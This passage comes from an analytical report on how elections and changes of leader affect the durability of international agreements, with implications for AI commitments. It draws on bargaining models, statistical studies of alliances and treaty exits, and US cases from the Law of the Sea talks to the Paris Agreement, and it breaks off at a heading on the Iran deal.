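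Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes the partner notices at once when a new government stops complying. If detection took a year, and the partner's payoff that year was −5, the case with T = 9 would fail at h = 0.10 as well. The model also includes only two states. If the partner had agreements with two other states, each with a 10% risk of quitting, and either could bring down the whole arrangement, d(1 − h) would become 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and the case with T = 9 would again fail.

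The model also assumes that payoffs stay the same from year to year, which is especially doubtful for AI. McGillivray and Smith show with their own numbers that if T, the payoff from cheating, jumps from 4 to 10 for a single period, the discount factor d needed to sustain cooperation in that period rises from 0.5 to 0.875. An unexpected AI breakthrough could cause such a jump.

The model leaves out bargaining. Its governments can only comply or quit, while real governments also renegotiate, weaken their promises or choose terms with the next election in mind. The model also treats h as fixed, although an agreement's popularity may affect who wins the election.

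### Negotiating abroad and at home

Putnam gave the best-known account of how domestic politics affects an ongoing negotiation, which he described as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with domestic parties, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a deal must be acceptable at both. A country's "win-set" is the set of deals its domestic groups would approve. Agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

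Suppose two governments are negotiating how many inspections of AI laboratories to allow each year. Domestic groups in the first country will accept at most six, and those in the second insist on at least four, so the governments can agree on any number from four to six. If an election in the first country brings in a coalition that will accept at most two, no deal is possible, even if the same diplomats are still negotiating and get on well.

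A small win-set, the range of agreements a side could get approved at home, makes agreement less likely but can improve the terms for that side. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The idea that domestic constraints strengthen a negotiator's position goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, and political scientists call it the Schelling conjecture. A government facing a hostile opposition can try the same argument by telling its partner to settle now because the alternative is worse.

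Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep it but cannot get approval at home. When a successor withdraws from an agreement, the defection is involuntary for the leader who signed it but voluntary for the successor. A foreign partner deciding whether to trust that country again has to judge which description matters more.

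At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, governments paid close attention to what each leader could deliver. President Carter promised to end government control of American oil prices by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted, although nothing in the text protected them if he failed to follow. Carter's domestic advisers won a delay of the most unpopular step until after the presidential election. Carter lost that election, but governments eventually carried out nearly every pledge made at Bonn. Putnam attributes the deal to factions inside each government that already wanted these policies. If such factions stay in place, they can sustain a commitment after the leader who made it has gone.

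Putnam admitted the main weakness: "Metaphors are not theories." His framework lists factors that might matter but not how much each one does, and after the event a large or small enough win-set can explain almost any outcome. The focus on ratification also fits AI poorly. Putnam used the word broadly, for any domestic approval that an agreement needs in practice, but later work in this tradition mostly studies a formal vote on a finished text. Few AI commitments face such a vote, so the nearest thing to ratification may be the next election. The government that voters elect can reopen the deal, which a legislature voting yes or no cannot do.

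### Deals that change elections

Buisseret and Bernhardt built a model around this difference. A foreign government wants a joint project more than anyone in the home country does. The home country has two parties, one friendlier to the project than the other, and neither will take part without a concession, such as money or an exemption from a rule. The foreign government makes an offer, and the home government accepts or refuses. An election follows. Then an event changes how attractive the project looks to everyone in the home country, and the two governments can renegotiate. If they signed a deal before the election, its terms apply unless both governments agree to new ones or the home government withdraws.

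The foreign government wants the project at the lowest price. The parties want good terms and to hold office. Voters want to get as much as possible from the foreign government without losing a project they value.

If the agreement does not affect the election, the risk of turnover does not affect whether the governments reach a deal. They sign whenever the immediate joint gain is positive, and the foreign government offers just enough to secure acceptance. This is a useful benchmark for the more technical AI commitments, such as a memorandum between two safety institutes. Such a memorandum is unlikely to move many votes, so an approaching election should do little to change it through this channel.

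The results are different when voters respond to the deal. A hostile government can obtain more in a renegotiation because its threat to leave is more credible, but it is also more likely to actually leave. Voters lean towards the hostile party when the existing terms are poor, because there is a lot left to win, and towards the friendly party when the terms are generous, because they have something to protect.

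In a made-up example, the project is worth 4 to the foreign government, −1 to the friendly party and −3 to the hostile one, before any concession. In the model, a voter prefers the hostile party if the voter's own value for the project is at or below a cut-off. The cut-off is the average of the two parties' values, here −2, plus whatever part of the foreign government's 4 is still unclaimed. With a standing concession of 2, the cut-off is −2 + 2 = 0, so even a voter who values the project at −1, as the friendly party does, votes for the hostile party to get a larger concession. With a concession of 3.5, the cut-off falls to −1.5, and the same voter supports the friendly party.

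Incumbents and their foreign partners can anticipate a change of government. A friendly incumbent and the foreign government both want the friendly party to win, and a generous deal helps it. When an election is close, they may therefore sign even if the project's immediate joint value is negative, and the foreign government may offer more than it needs to. A hostile incumbent may turn down a deal close to an election even if it would benefit both countries, because good terms would make voters want a government that would preserve them. Hostile governments sign less often in this model, but when they do sign, they get larger concessions than friendly ones would.

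The model can also reverse the Schelling conjecture. As the opposition becomes more extreme, it may become less electable, which gives the foreign government less reason to make concessions to the incumbent to keep the opposition out. Under some conditions, the foreign government's offer then falls. The incumbent can therefore get a better offer when the opposition is moderately hostile and has a real chance of winning than when it is extreme and has no chance.

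An obvious objection is that voters rarely know the terms of an international agreement, let alone who would renegotiate it better. *Reelection and Renegotiation* partly answers this with a version of its model in which voters reward or punish the incumbent for results so far. In that version, a hostile incumbent and the foreign government still clash if the agreement matters enough to voters and the parties are far enough apart, but the friendly incumbent may then get the larger concession. So the prediction about who gets better terms depends on how voters think, which is hard to observe. The model also includes an election in only one country. Buisseret and Bernhardt consider adding elections on both sides the most pressing next step, and until someone does, the model fits a democracy negotiating with an entrenched government better than two democracies negotiating with each other.

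### Treaties that are weak on purpose

Governments can also use an agreement's weakness to win votes. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) tries to explain why democracies negotiate so many environmental treaties without effective enforcement. In its model, a home country's pollution harms a foreign country. The two negotiate a treaty that requires the home country to clean up and sets a sanction if it does not. The home country then holds an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction.

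In Battaglini and Harstad's model, the home country has a green party and a brown party. Suppose the green party puts the cost of compliance at 2, the brown party at 6, and the median voter at 4. A sanction of 7 would make both parties comply. Battaglini and Harstad call this a strong treaty, and it gives the voter no reason to prefer either party. A sanction below 2 would make neither party comply, so it doesn't affect the vote either. A sanction between 2 and 6 produces a weak treaty, which only the green party would honour.

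A green incumbent does best with a sanction just below 6. The brown party would still refuse to comply, so the voter has a reason to vote green and bear the compliance cost of 4 rather than a sanction of almost 6. A brown incumbent does best with a sanction just above 2. The green party would comply, so the voter has a reason to vote brown and bear the small sanction rather than the cost of 4. If the parties care enough about office, both will choose weak treaties, even when a strong treaty, or none at all, would be better for the two countries together.

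Weak enforcement also encourages exaggerated promises. When negotiators can choose how much to promise, they raise the target because they expect that the brown party may fall short. The more they value office, the wider the gap between what the treaty promises and what a brown government would do. Under this theory, we would therefore expect parties on either side to make large promises with soft enforcement shortly before an election.

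A government that favoured AI regulation could sign an agreement with penalties slightly too weak to bind its opponents, and then campaign as the only party that would respect it. Battaglini and Harstad find that incumbents may also underinvest in making compliance cheaper, because both parties would comply if it were cheap, which would remove the difference between them. By analogy, an incumbent who wanted to keep AI safety as an election issue would have a reason to neglect cheap verification methods, even though they would help the agreement survive if the incumbent lost.

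One example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. American negotiators had aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level, because they expected resistance in the Senate. Late in the talks, in 1997, Vice-President Al Gore took charge and pushed the delegation to accept a 7% cut from that level. The Senate unanimously opposed such a treaty, but the Clinton administration hoped the 2000 elections would improve the chances of ratification. Gore lost to George W. Bush, who soon dropped the plans to ratify.

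The sequence of events fits the theory, but the model assumes that the winner of the election alone decides whether to comply. If Gore had won, he would still have needed 67 votes in the Senate, so the treaty might well have failed anyway. He may also have sincerely wanted a larger cut. A simpler reason for governments to sign weak agreements on AI is that they want to remain free to develop it, whoever is in power. The electoral explanation requires parties that openly disagree about whether to comply, because a weak text gives no party an advantage when all the main parties want the same freedom.

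Theorists also disagree about whether elections lead incumbents to promise more or less. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, incumbents promise too much. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, models a similar environmental negotiation between two countries and finds that, to stay electable, a green incumbent must often moderate its aims and promise less than it would like. Small changes in assumptions produce these different results, so neither model is a safe basis for predicting what a particular government will sign before a particular election.

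### Signing early or waiting

In these models, two governments that like each other have a clear motive to finish a deal before an election. A signed deal becomes the starting point for whoever wins, and it may help the friendlier side to win. In 1977 American officials judged that delay in the Panama Canal talks endangered President Omar Torrijos's position, and that it would probably be impossible to negotiate with Panama without him. Putnam concludes from cases like this that negotiators should want their counterparts to be popular at home. Counterparts can exploit this, as the weak Italian government did in the 1954 talks over Trieste. It warned two or three times that it could lose the election without a concession, and according to the British negotiator this almost always worked.

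A government that wants to sign before an election does not necessarily want to sign as soon as possible. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that a friendly government might wait until the election is near, because its foreign partner will then offer better terms to keep it in office. A hostile government might hurry to sign while the election is still too distant to affect the terms. Waiting is risky for the friendly government, because talks can overrun and leave its successor with a draft instead of an agreement.

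The foreign partner may prefer to wait for a friendlier government. Suppose a deal today is worth 10 to the partner. A deal in a year would be worth 14 with a friendlier government and 4 with a less friendly one, and the partner discounts the delay by 10%. If today's deal would last no matter who won power and could not be improved later, waiting would be better only if the friendlier side had more than about a 71% chance of winning.

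Suppose that a less friendly government would abandon today's deal, leaving the partner with 4 anyway. Signing early then no longer protects against the bad result, and waiting is the better choice if the friendlier side has more than about a 13% chance of winning. (These numbers are also invented.) Partners therefore have a reason to delay agreements that are easy to drop, as most AI commitments are. They have less reason to wait if the friendlier government would improve an early deal rather than just keep its terms, since they could sign now and ask for more later.

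Timing alone is poor evidence of either strategy. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention two months before the election of November 2024, and Biden and Xi announced their understanding on nuclear weapons shortly after it. The administration appears to have hurried both. But the United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, and nine other parties, which had no American electoral deadline, signed at the same ceremony.

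Waiting also requires predicting another country's politics, which governments tend to get wrong. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn in 1978 usually misjudged domestic politics abroad. Most American officials did not realise that German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately wanted much of what they were asking for, although he resisted their demands in public.

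## What statistical studies show about leadership change and treaties

Political scientists have compared large numbers of alliances, treaties and military operations, with and without a change of leader, to find out whether such a change most often repairs an agreement, ruins it or makes no difference. None of this work covers AI, and most of the data ends by 2010.

### Alliances and trade

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that nondemocracies were more likely to break off an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader relied on different supporters, but that such a change had no effect in democracies. They measured whether the alliance stayed in force, so an alliance that a new government had stopped caring about would still count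 as intact.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to United Nations voting, economic sanctions and trade, using leadership transitions around the world from 1918 to 2018. Democracies were again steadier than nondemocracies on alliances, votes and sanctions after a change in the leader's supporting coalition, but on trade a new coalition made policy change more likely in both kinds of state.

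McGillivray and Smith reached a different result in 2004, when they tested their theory of leader-specific punishment on trade between pairs of states. Trade fell after a new leader took over in a nondemocracy, but turnover in a democracy made little difference. Both findings could be right if most democratic turnover doesn't affect trade and only a change in the leader's supporting coalition disrupts it.

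### Ratification

A treaty that a state has signed but not ratified is more vulnerable to a change of leader. Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, studied multilateral treaties since the Cold War and found that ratification became less likely when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the old one had. Nearly all the signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention have yet to ratify it.

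Böhmelt considered only cases in which the previous leader had plausibly supported ratification. That makes sense for his question, but it means the study could not detect cases in which a new leader revives a treaty that the old one had blocked. Vignoli and Onderco mention an example from Brazil, where ratification of the nuclear weapons ban stopped under President Bolsonaro and resumed under President Lula. Böhmelt's result therefore does not show that turnover reduces ratification overall.

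### Leaving a military coalition

Governments often join a military operation without a treaty that obliges them to stay, which makes troop contributions a useful comparison for non-binding AI commitments. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, studied 143 troop contributions by 62 states to 43 operations. They counted a state as defecting if it pulled out, or changed its troops' mission, before the country leading the operation did. There were 19 defections, and the contributing state changed leader during 33 of the contributions.

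Turnover raised the probability of defection by about 10 percentage points on average, after controlling for factors such as distance, regime type and the kind of conflict. States that change leaders may differ from those that do not, so Pilster and colleagues also matched each of the 33 contributions that had turnover with a similar one that did not. In the matched sample, the estimated effect was 11 to 28 percentage points.

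They also estimated the risk for a typical contribution in different political circumstances.

| Contributing state | Same leader | New leader |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no election during the operation | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Democracy, election during the operation | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Nondemocracy, no election during the operation | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Nondemocracy, election during the operation | 2.8% | 6.2% |

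A new leader roughly doubles the risk in every row of the table. In a democracy, an election roughly triples it, even if the incumbent stays, so a foreign partner that watches only for a new leader would miss this risk. In early 1993, for example, Paul Keating's government in Australia insisted on bringing its troops home early from Somalia so that the opposition could not attack it over them before the March election.

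These percentages are much less certain than they look, because the model behind the table has 14 explanatory terms and only 19 defections to fit them to. A few different cases could have changed the results a good deal. Only two of the defections followed a change of supporting coalition in a democracy, too few for Pilster and colleagues to test whether it matters which party the new leader comes from.

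In one case, turnover seems to have mattered without a change of party. Australia had four prime ministers while it fought in Vietnam, all from the Liberal Party. The first two wanted to stop communism far from Australian shores. The third, John Gorton, doubted that Australia was strong enough for this and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. South Korea, which had the same president throughout, stayed until 1973. But the United States had begun withdrawing its troops earlier in 1969, so another Australian leader might have done the same.

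Evidence from the Iraq war suggests that leadership turnover is not a general cause of withdrawal. *Paths towards coalition defection* compares 51 leaders of 29 democracies in the American-led coalition. A change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new leader was from the left and no election was approaching. Many withdrawals were ordered by the same leaders who had sent the troops. An earlier study of the coalition by Tago, as summarised by Pilster and colleagues, also found that turnover had no effect by itself, although countries were more likely to leave in election months. Turnover probably raises the risk of withdrawal on average, mostly because some new leaders take office already wanting to leave.

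### Rivals testing a new leader

New leaders also affect how rivals behave. Amanda Licht, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Scott Wolford studied disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007, and Binghamton University's *Turnover test* summarises their results. A rival does not know how tough a new leader is, so it is tempted to push for concessions. The new leader, afraid of looking weak, responds more aggressively than an established one would. Both sides take risks that could start a war neither wants. Licht and her co-authors call this the turnover trap.

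In democracies, the danger of escalation rose when power passed to another party. In autocracies, it rose when the newcomer had been close to the old regime. An autocrat who has just overthrown the old regime is usually busy with domestic problems, and rivals may not expect such a leader to last. The risk of escalation falls as the two sides learn about each other.

For democracies, this finding is in tension with the alliance research, in which a new party in power made no difference. But allies have already written down what they expect of each other, while rivals in a dispute have to guess. Rivals with an understanding on AI could face the same problem after an election, even if the new government had no objection to its terms. This is an extrapolation, since the study measures the escalation of disputes, not the survival of agreements.

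### What leaving a treaty costs

If other states punished every broken commitment, a new government would have good reason to keep its predecessor's promises. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt studied one form of punishment by measuring whether other states become less willing to join treaties with a country that has left one.

The data covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt looked at 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while the others stayed. For each case, he counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states ratified each year. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, before and after the exit.

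This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. In Schmidt's own illustration, members go from an average of 1.5 such ratifications to 0.5, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is

(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5.

The members' total fall was 1, but half of it would probably have happened anyway.

In the real data, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state over seven years, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 339 ratifications over the seven years instead of 368, or only about one fewer per member.

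Non-members did not change their behaviour. They knew about the exit, since withdrawals are public, but it had not damaged any of their own agreements. Schmidt also tested whether relations had soured beforehand by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. He found no drop in members' ratifications before the real exit, so the quarrel leading up to it is less likely to explain the result.

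The members reacted about as strongly when the departing state changed leaders within six years as when it did not. Under leader-specific punishment, a new leader should have brought some forgiveness. Survey experiments by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth also suggested that part of a country's reputation leaves with its leader. Schmidt did find that after France left NATO's status of forces agreement, cooperation recovered around the time of de Gaulle's death, but he thinks this well-known case is probably an exception.

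Concern for reputation therefore restrains a successor who dislikes an inherited treaty, but only weakly. Leaving will annoy the other members but won't put off potential partners elsewhere. A leader with four years in office will also be gone before the full consequences arrive, and the next government will face the rest even if it opposed the exit.

Schmidt found that members penalised an exit more heavily when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. For treaties with fewer than 19 members, the effect was not statistically significant. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties mostly affected cooperation in those two fields, while exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the latter result rests largely on economic ones.

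One state's exit can also make others more likely. Schmidt cites von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who found this pattern in withdrawals from international organisations. His own figures are consistent with it, since 350 of the 572 exits in which other parties stayed behind came after another state had already left the same treaty. Some of those states may simply have had the same reason to leave.

Like Helfer's count of exits, Schmidt's data leaves out states that stop complying without formally withdrawing, and it counts a minor technical treaty the same as a major one. It also captures punishment of a country only through fewer ratifications, so it would miss partners that instead shared less intelligence or raised tariffs.

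### Are democracies less reliable?

Most research disagrees with the idea that democracies make poor partners because they keep changing leaders, a worry that goes back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville. Janusch (2019), in *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief*, lists three reasons scholars give. Democratic leaders need broad support, so their policies differ less from their predecessors'. Legislatures and other institutions make it harder to undo a commitment. And voters may punish a leader who breaks the country's commitments.

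Leeds and Savun, in *Terminating Alliances*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to break off alliances between 1816 and 1989. Gartzke and Gleditsch, by contrast, argued in 2004 that regular turnover makes democracies less reliable allies. Leeds and Savun measured whether an alliance stayed in force, while Gartzke and Gleditsch measured whether states came to an ally's aid when war broke out. A democracy could keep an alliance in force and still not aid its ally in a war.

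Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds) found that democracies design alliances with more limited obligations, which they expect to be able to keep. If so, their good record comes partly from caution when making commitments, and that record would not protect an ambitious agreement that a democracy signed in a hurry.

The number of treaties a state has left is also a poor measure of its reliability, because few people would hold some of those withdrawals against it. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The states most prone to leaving included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even after allowing for how many treaties they had joined. Some of the withdrawals were from old labour conventions that restricted women's work, and the states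 with the strongest women's and workers' rights were the most likely to leave them.

The two sides of the debate also tend not to address each other's points about how often governments change. In an invented example, a democracy changes its governing coalition every eight years, and each new government has a 5% chance of ending a given agreement. A nondemocracy changes coalition once in 24 years, with a 15% chance. Over 24 years, the democracy has a 14% chance of ending the agreement and the nondemocracy has a 15% chance. The totals are similar because the democracy has three times as many changes, each with a third of the risk. A partner planning for the next five years should worry more about the democracy if an election is due, and more about the nondemocracy if its ruler is old or insecure.

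The evidence shows fairly clearly that democracies keep formal alliance commitments more reliably than nondemocracies. Their advantage is less certain for troop contributions. It shrinks around elections, and Pilster and colleagues found little advantage when they compared democracies and nondemocracies that both held elections during an operation. On trade, Leeds and Mattes examined a century of data and found that democracies, like nondemocracies, change course after a change of coalition.

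### How far this carries over to AI

Alliances are the best-studied commitments, but they are probably a poor guide to AI agreements. An alliance is usually a treaty with a planned end date, so researchers can tell when a state breaks it off early. A declaration on AI is not a treaty and has no planned end date.

The most encouraging evidence for non-binding commitments comes from votes in the UN General Assembly, where a government can change how it votes whenever it likes. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a country's voting shifts when a new leader relies on a different supporting coalition, especially in nondemocracies. Democracies' consistency therefore does not depend entirely on treaties. But many of these votes are on subjects that don't decide elections, and a new president may never look at most of them, whereas a limit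 on training frontier models would get far more attention.

Such a limit would also divide voters and industries, so it looks more like trade policy, where democracies lose their advantage. A memorandum between two safety institutes might be more like a routine UN vote.

The small number of states is a harder problem. A statistical average is useful to someone with dozens of agreements, but an agreement between the United States and China depends on two governments, and either could depart from the average. Both would also be leading states in any such agreement, and Pilster and colleagues excluded leading states from their analysis because such states have stronger reasons to see an operation through. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so there is no recent change of leader from which to judge how turnover would affect its AI commitments. If the alliance results apply at all, those commitments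 should be fairly safe from turnover until Xi is succeeded, and then at risk if his successor relies on different groups for support.

An AI agreement would probably involve security or economic interests, and a major power's exit would be conspicuous. Schmidt's findings suggest that both should increase the penalty for leaving. However, he excluded bilateral and informal agreements, and found no clear effect for small treaties. A government that dropped a two-country understanding on AI might well annoy the other side, but these data give no reason to expect a measurable penalty from anyone else.

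### The United States since 2017

The US presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each change brought reversals. President Trump abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement the United States had signed but not ratified, and left the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, and Trump announced another withdrawal after returning to office. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the finding that democracies keep to their agreements when leaders change.

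Some of this fits the older data. A new leader with different supporters abandoned an unratified agreement, as one would expect from Böhmelt's results. The agreement concerned trade, an area where Leeds and Mattes found democracies no steadier than other states. Trump threatened to leave NATO in his first term but stayed, which is consistent with the research on alliances.

Janusch argues that the forces that normally keep democracies consistent have weakened in the United States. The parties have moved further apart, so a change of president brings a larger change of policy. Presidents also rely more on executive agreements and political commitments, which a successor can easily undo. Inkstick's *The Leftovers, Part I* also describes an uncertain future for American agreements that are not treaties.

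Voters may not restrain leaders much either. In polls that Janusch cites, 59% of Americans opposed leaving the Paris Agreement and 28% approved, while 63% opposed leaving the Iran deal and 29% approved. But most Republican voters supported the withdrawals, and even Republicans who didn't were unlikely to vote against a president of their own party over the issue.

Legal form does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Trump's first administration also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, both of which the Senate had approved. Janusch also attributes to Trump a personal habit of feeling bound only by deals he negotiated himself, which polarisation cannot fully explain. If Janusch is right, the AI understandings Trump reached with Xi in 2026 are safer while Trump remains in office than anything he inherited from Biden. Past cases give little indication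 of what his successor will do with them.

Three changes of party make the older average a risky basis for planning, though they are too few to show that the United States has permanently become an exception. The risk is greater for AI because American commitments in this field are mostly informal, the parties may come to disagree about them, and the datasets contain few cases of a leading power in that position.

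## Earlier treaties that new governments interrupted, left or kept

In six of the well-documented cases of a leading power changing course, a new American president inherited an agreement that other governments expected the United States to finish, keep or extend. These six cases show what new governments changed and what their partners could do about it. They cannot be used to estimate how often turnover does harm, because they all come from one country and are well known partly because something went wrong.

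### The Law of the Sea conference, 1981

By early 1981, governments had spent seven years negotiating a convention to govern the oceans. Under the draft, industrial states got navigation rights, including passage for warships through straits, in exchange for giving developing countries a share in mining the deep seabed, through an international authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Delegates from 158 nations expected to complete the 320 articles in New York that March, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981). Americans had worked on the text under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, so the talks had already continued through one change of party in the White House.

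Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. On 2 March his officials changed the delegation's mandate, deciding that the law of the sea talks must not conclude until they had reviewed the whole draft. On 7 March, two days before the session, the White House asked George Aldrich, the acting head of the delegation, to resign. His replacement, Malone, told the Secretary of State in *Status of the Law of the Sea Negotiations* that the administration had removed eight people, including Aldrich, and added three. According to talking points from that week, officials wanted "our own man" in charge and feared that Aldrich "might not be amenable to carrying out instructions".

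The delegation spent the rest of the year keeping its options open. Under the State Department's *Instructions for the U.S. Delegation to the Resumed Tenth Session* (1981), it had to stop other states from formalising the draft and find out which changes they might accept. The changes that Washington wanted included:

- a permanent American seat on the seabed authority's council;
- the power to block its important decisions, alone or with one or two like-minded states;
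- an end to limits on seabed production;
- an end to the rule that mining companies must hand over technology.

In January 1982 Reagan sent the delegation back to negotiate in earnest, with six objectives for the mining rules. The delegation achieved almost nothing. Eleven countries, including Canada and Australia, tried to broker a compromise and failed. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, after making only eight minor changes to the mining rules. An interagency paper that Bremer forwarded to the White House (*Report to the President on Law of the Sea*, 1982) blamed the Soviet bloc and the developing countries' refusal to negotiate seriously. It also conceded that many allies thought the convention as a whole served them well, even if they disliked the mining rules.

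Reagan announced on 9 July that the United States would not sign the convention because of its rules on seabed mining. In *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference* (1982), he accepted that most of the convention suited American interests and that market conditions did not yet justify such mining. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that his advisers disagreed about what would follow. Edwin Meese believed the mining regime would collapse under its own weight, while Deputy Secretary of State Walter Stoessel saw little chance of building an alternative with allies.

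Both were partly right. Hollick's *The Oceans* records that 119 nations signed the convention in December 1982 without the United States. But most industrial countries that signed then held off ratifying, so the mining regime lacked the states with the money and technology to use it.

### How the seabed rules changed without bringing the United States in

UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened informal consultations on the mining rules in July 1990, which led to a supplementary agreement in July 1994. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman 1994) compares the supplementary agreement with the Reagan administration's objections point by point. Oxman was not a detached observer, since he had chaired the American delegation in Malone's absence in 1981. The agreement guarantees a council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force,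 which was the United States. Industrial countries can block most major decisions if three of the four members of one voting group agree. The production limits and compulsory technology transfer no longer apply.

Reagan's refusal contributed to the later changes by giving other governments a list of what to fix and a reason to fix it. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* gives other causes as well. Commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century, so developing countries were conceding less than they would have in 1982, and governments had come to favour markets. Then, in November 1993, the sixtieth ratification started a one-year countdown to the convention's entry into force. The change of US administration also helped, since the new Clinton administration had announced that April that it would take an active part in the talks, according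 to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, and Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. Republicans won control of the Senate the next month, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, became chair of the committee responsible for it. President George W. Bush later supported joining, and the committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. U.S. allies did respond to the changes, and most NATO members joined only once the 1994 agreement was complete, according to *Senate Executive Report 110-9*.

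The convention now has 172 parties, but the United States has still not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law that Congress had meant as a stopgap. The seabed authority and the European Commission dispute the legal basis for this (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). By November 2026 The Metals Company expected a decision on its commercial permit within weeks (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

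Other states therefore rewrote the rules largely to satisfy a country that still has not joined 32 years later. They may have misjudged how much its stated objections mattered. Groves (2007), in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, cites a June 1982 diary entry in which Reagan wrote that he would not sign even without the mining provisions. Groves was arguing against the convention, but if the entry reflects Reagan's settled view, no concession on mining would have persuaded him to sign.

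### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but contains no means of checking that states comply. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would add declarations of relevant facilities, visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. They had a chairman's draft by 2001 and hoped to finish before a review conference that November.

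On 25 July 2001, six months into George W. Bush's presidency, the United States rejected the draft protocol. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) told the other delegations that it would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Donald Mahley had also led the American delegation under Clinton, so Bush, unlike Reagan, changed the policy by giving the existing negotiator new instructions.

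The United States also rejected any further effort to negotiate such a protocol, which left the other countries with nothing to amend. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a "double rejection". *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord* (Islamweb, 2001) reported that Canada and South Africa expressed regret and Cuba complained of unilateralism, but no country continued the negotiations without the United States. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without an agreed report. *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* (Brugger) reported that the United States proposed ending the negotiating process in December, and that the uproar led the parties to suspend their review conference for almost a year. They later settled for regular expert meetings. A quarter of a century after the rejection, the convention still has no verification system.

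The change of president explains when the talks failed better than why they failed. Clinton's administration had already resisted intrusive visits, and several other governments were refusing to accept any text until their own demands were met. A Democratic successor might have kept talking for another year or two and then faced a choice between a weak protocol and none. The group also worked by consensus, so its members could not outvote the United States as the Law of the Sea conference had.

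### The Paris Agreement: out, in and out again

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to set their own targets for greenhouse gas emissions and report on them, but does not require them to meet those targets. The American delegation insisted on this because a binding target would have needed the Senate's approval, which President Obama could not get. He could join the agreement as written on his own authority, and a successor could leave it in the same way.

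Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but no party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years (Lannaman, 2026). The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first possible day, and left a year later. It was therefore a party for all but the last 11 weeks of Trump's first term. But Trump had said on the day of the announcement that the country would stop pursuing its target and paying into the UN's climate fund, so the delay preserved less than these dates suggest. The delay mainly let the next president undo the exit quickly. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, after an absence of 107 days.

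The three-year bar had long expired when Trump returned to office. He ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the UN received the notice a week later, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026 (MIA, *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect*, 2026). The country will be outside the agreement for the last three years of his term, compared with the last 11 weeks of his first.

The United States is the only country ever to have withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *US leaves Paris*, although Iran, Libya and Yemen have never joined. One country's exit tends to encourage others, but that has not happened here. One likely reason is that the agreement requires so little of its members that they would gain almost nothing by leaving. These weak requirements also make it hard to tell whether the remaining members are still doing what they would have done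 if the United States had stayed.

The United States would find it harder to join the Paris Agreement a third time. Only parties to the UN's 1992 climate convention can join, and in January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave that convention too, as ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026) noted. According to an explainer republished by Little Bunker (2026), a later president could rejoin the convention by asking the Senate for consent again, asking Congress to approve, or possibly acting alone. No president has tested the last option for a treaty that the Senate originally approved.

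### The Iran nuclear deal, 2018

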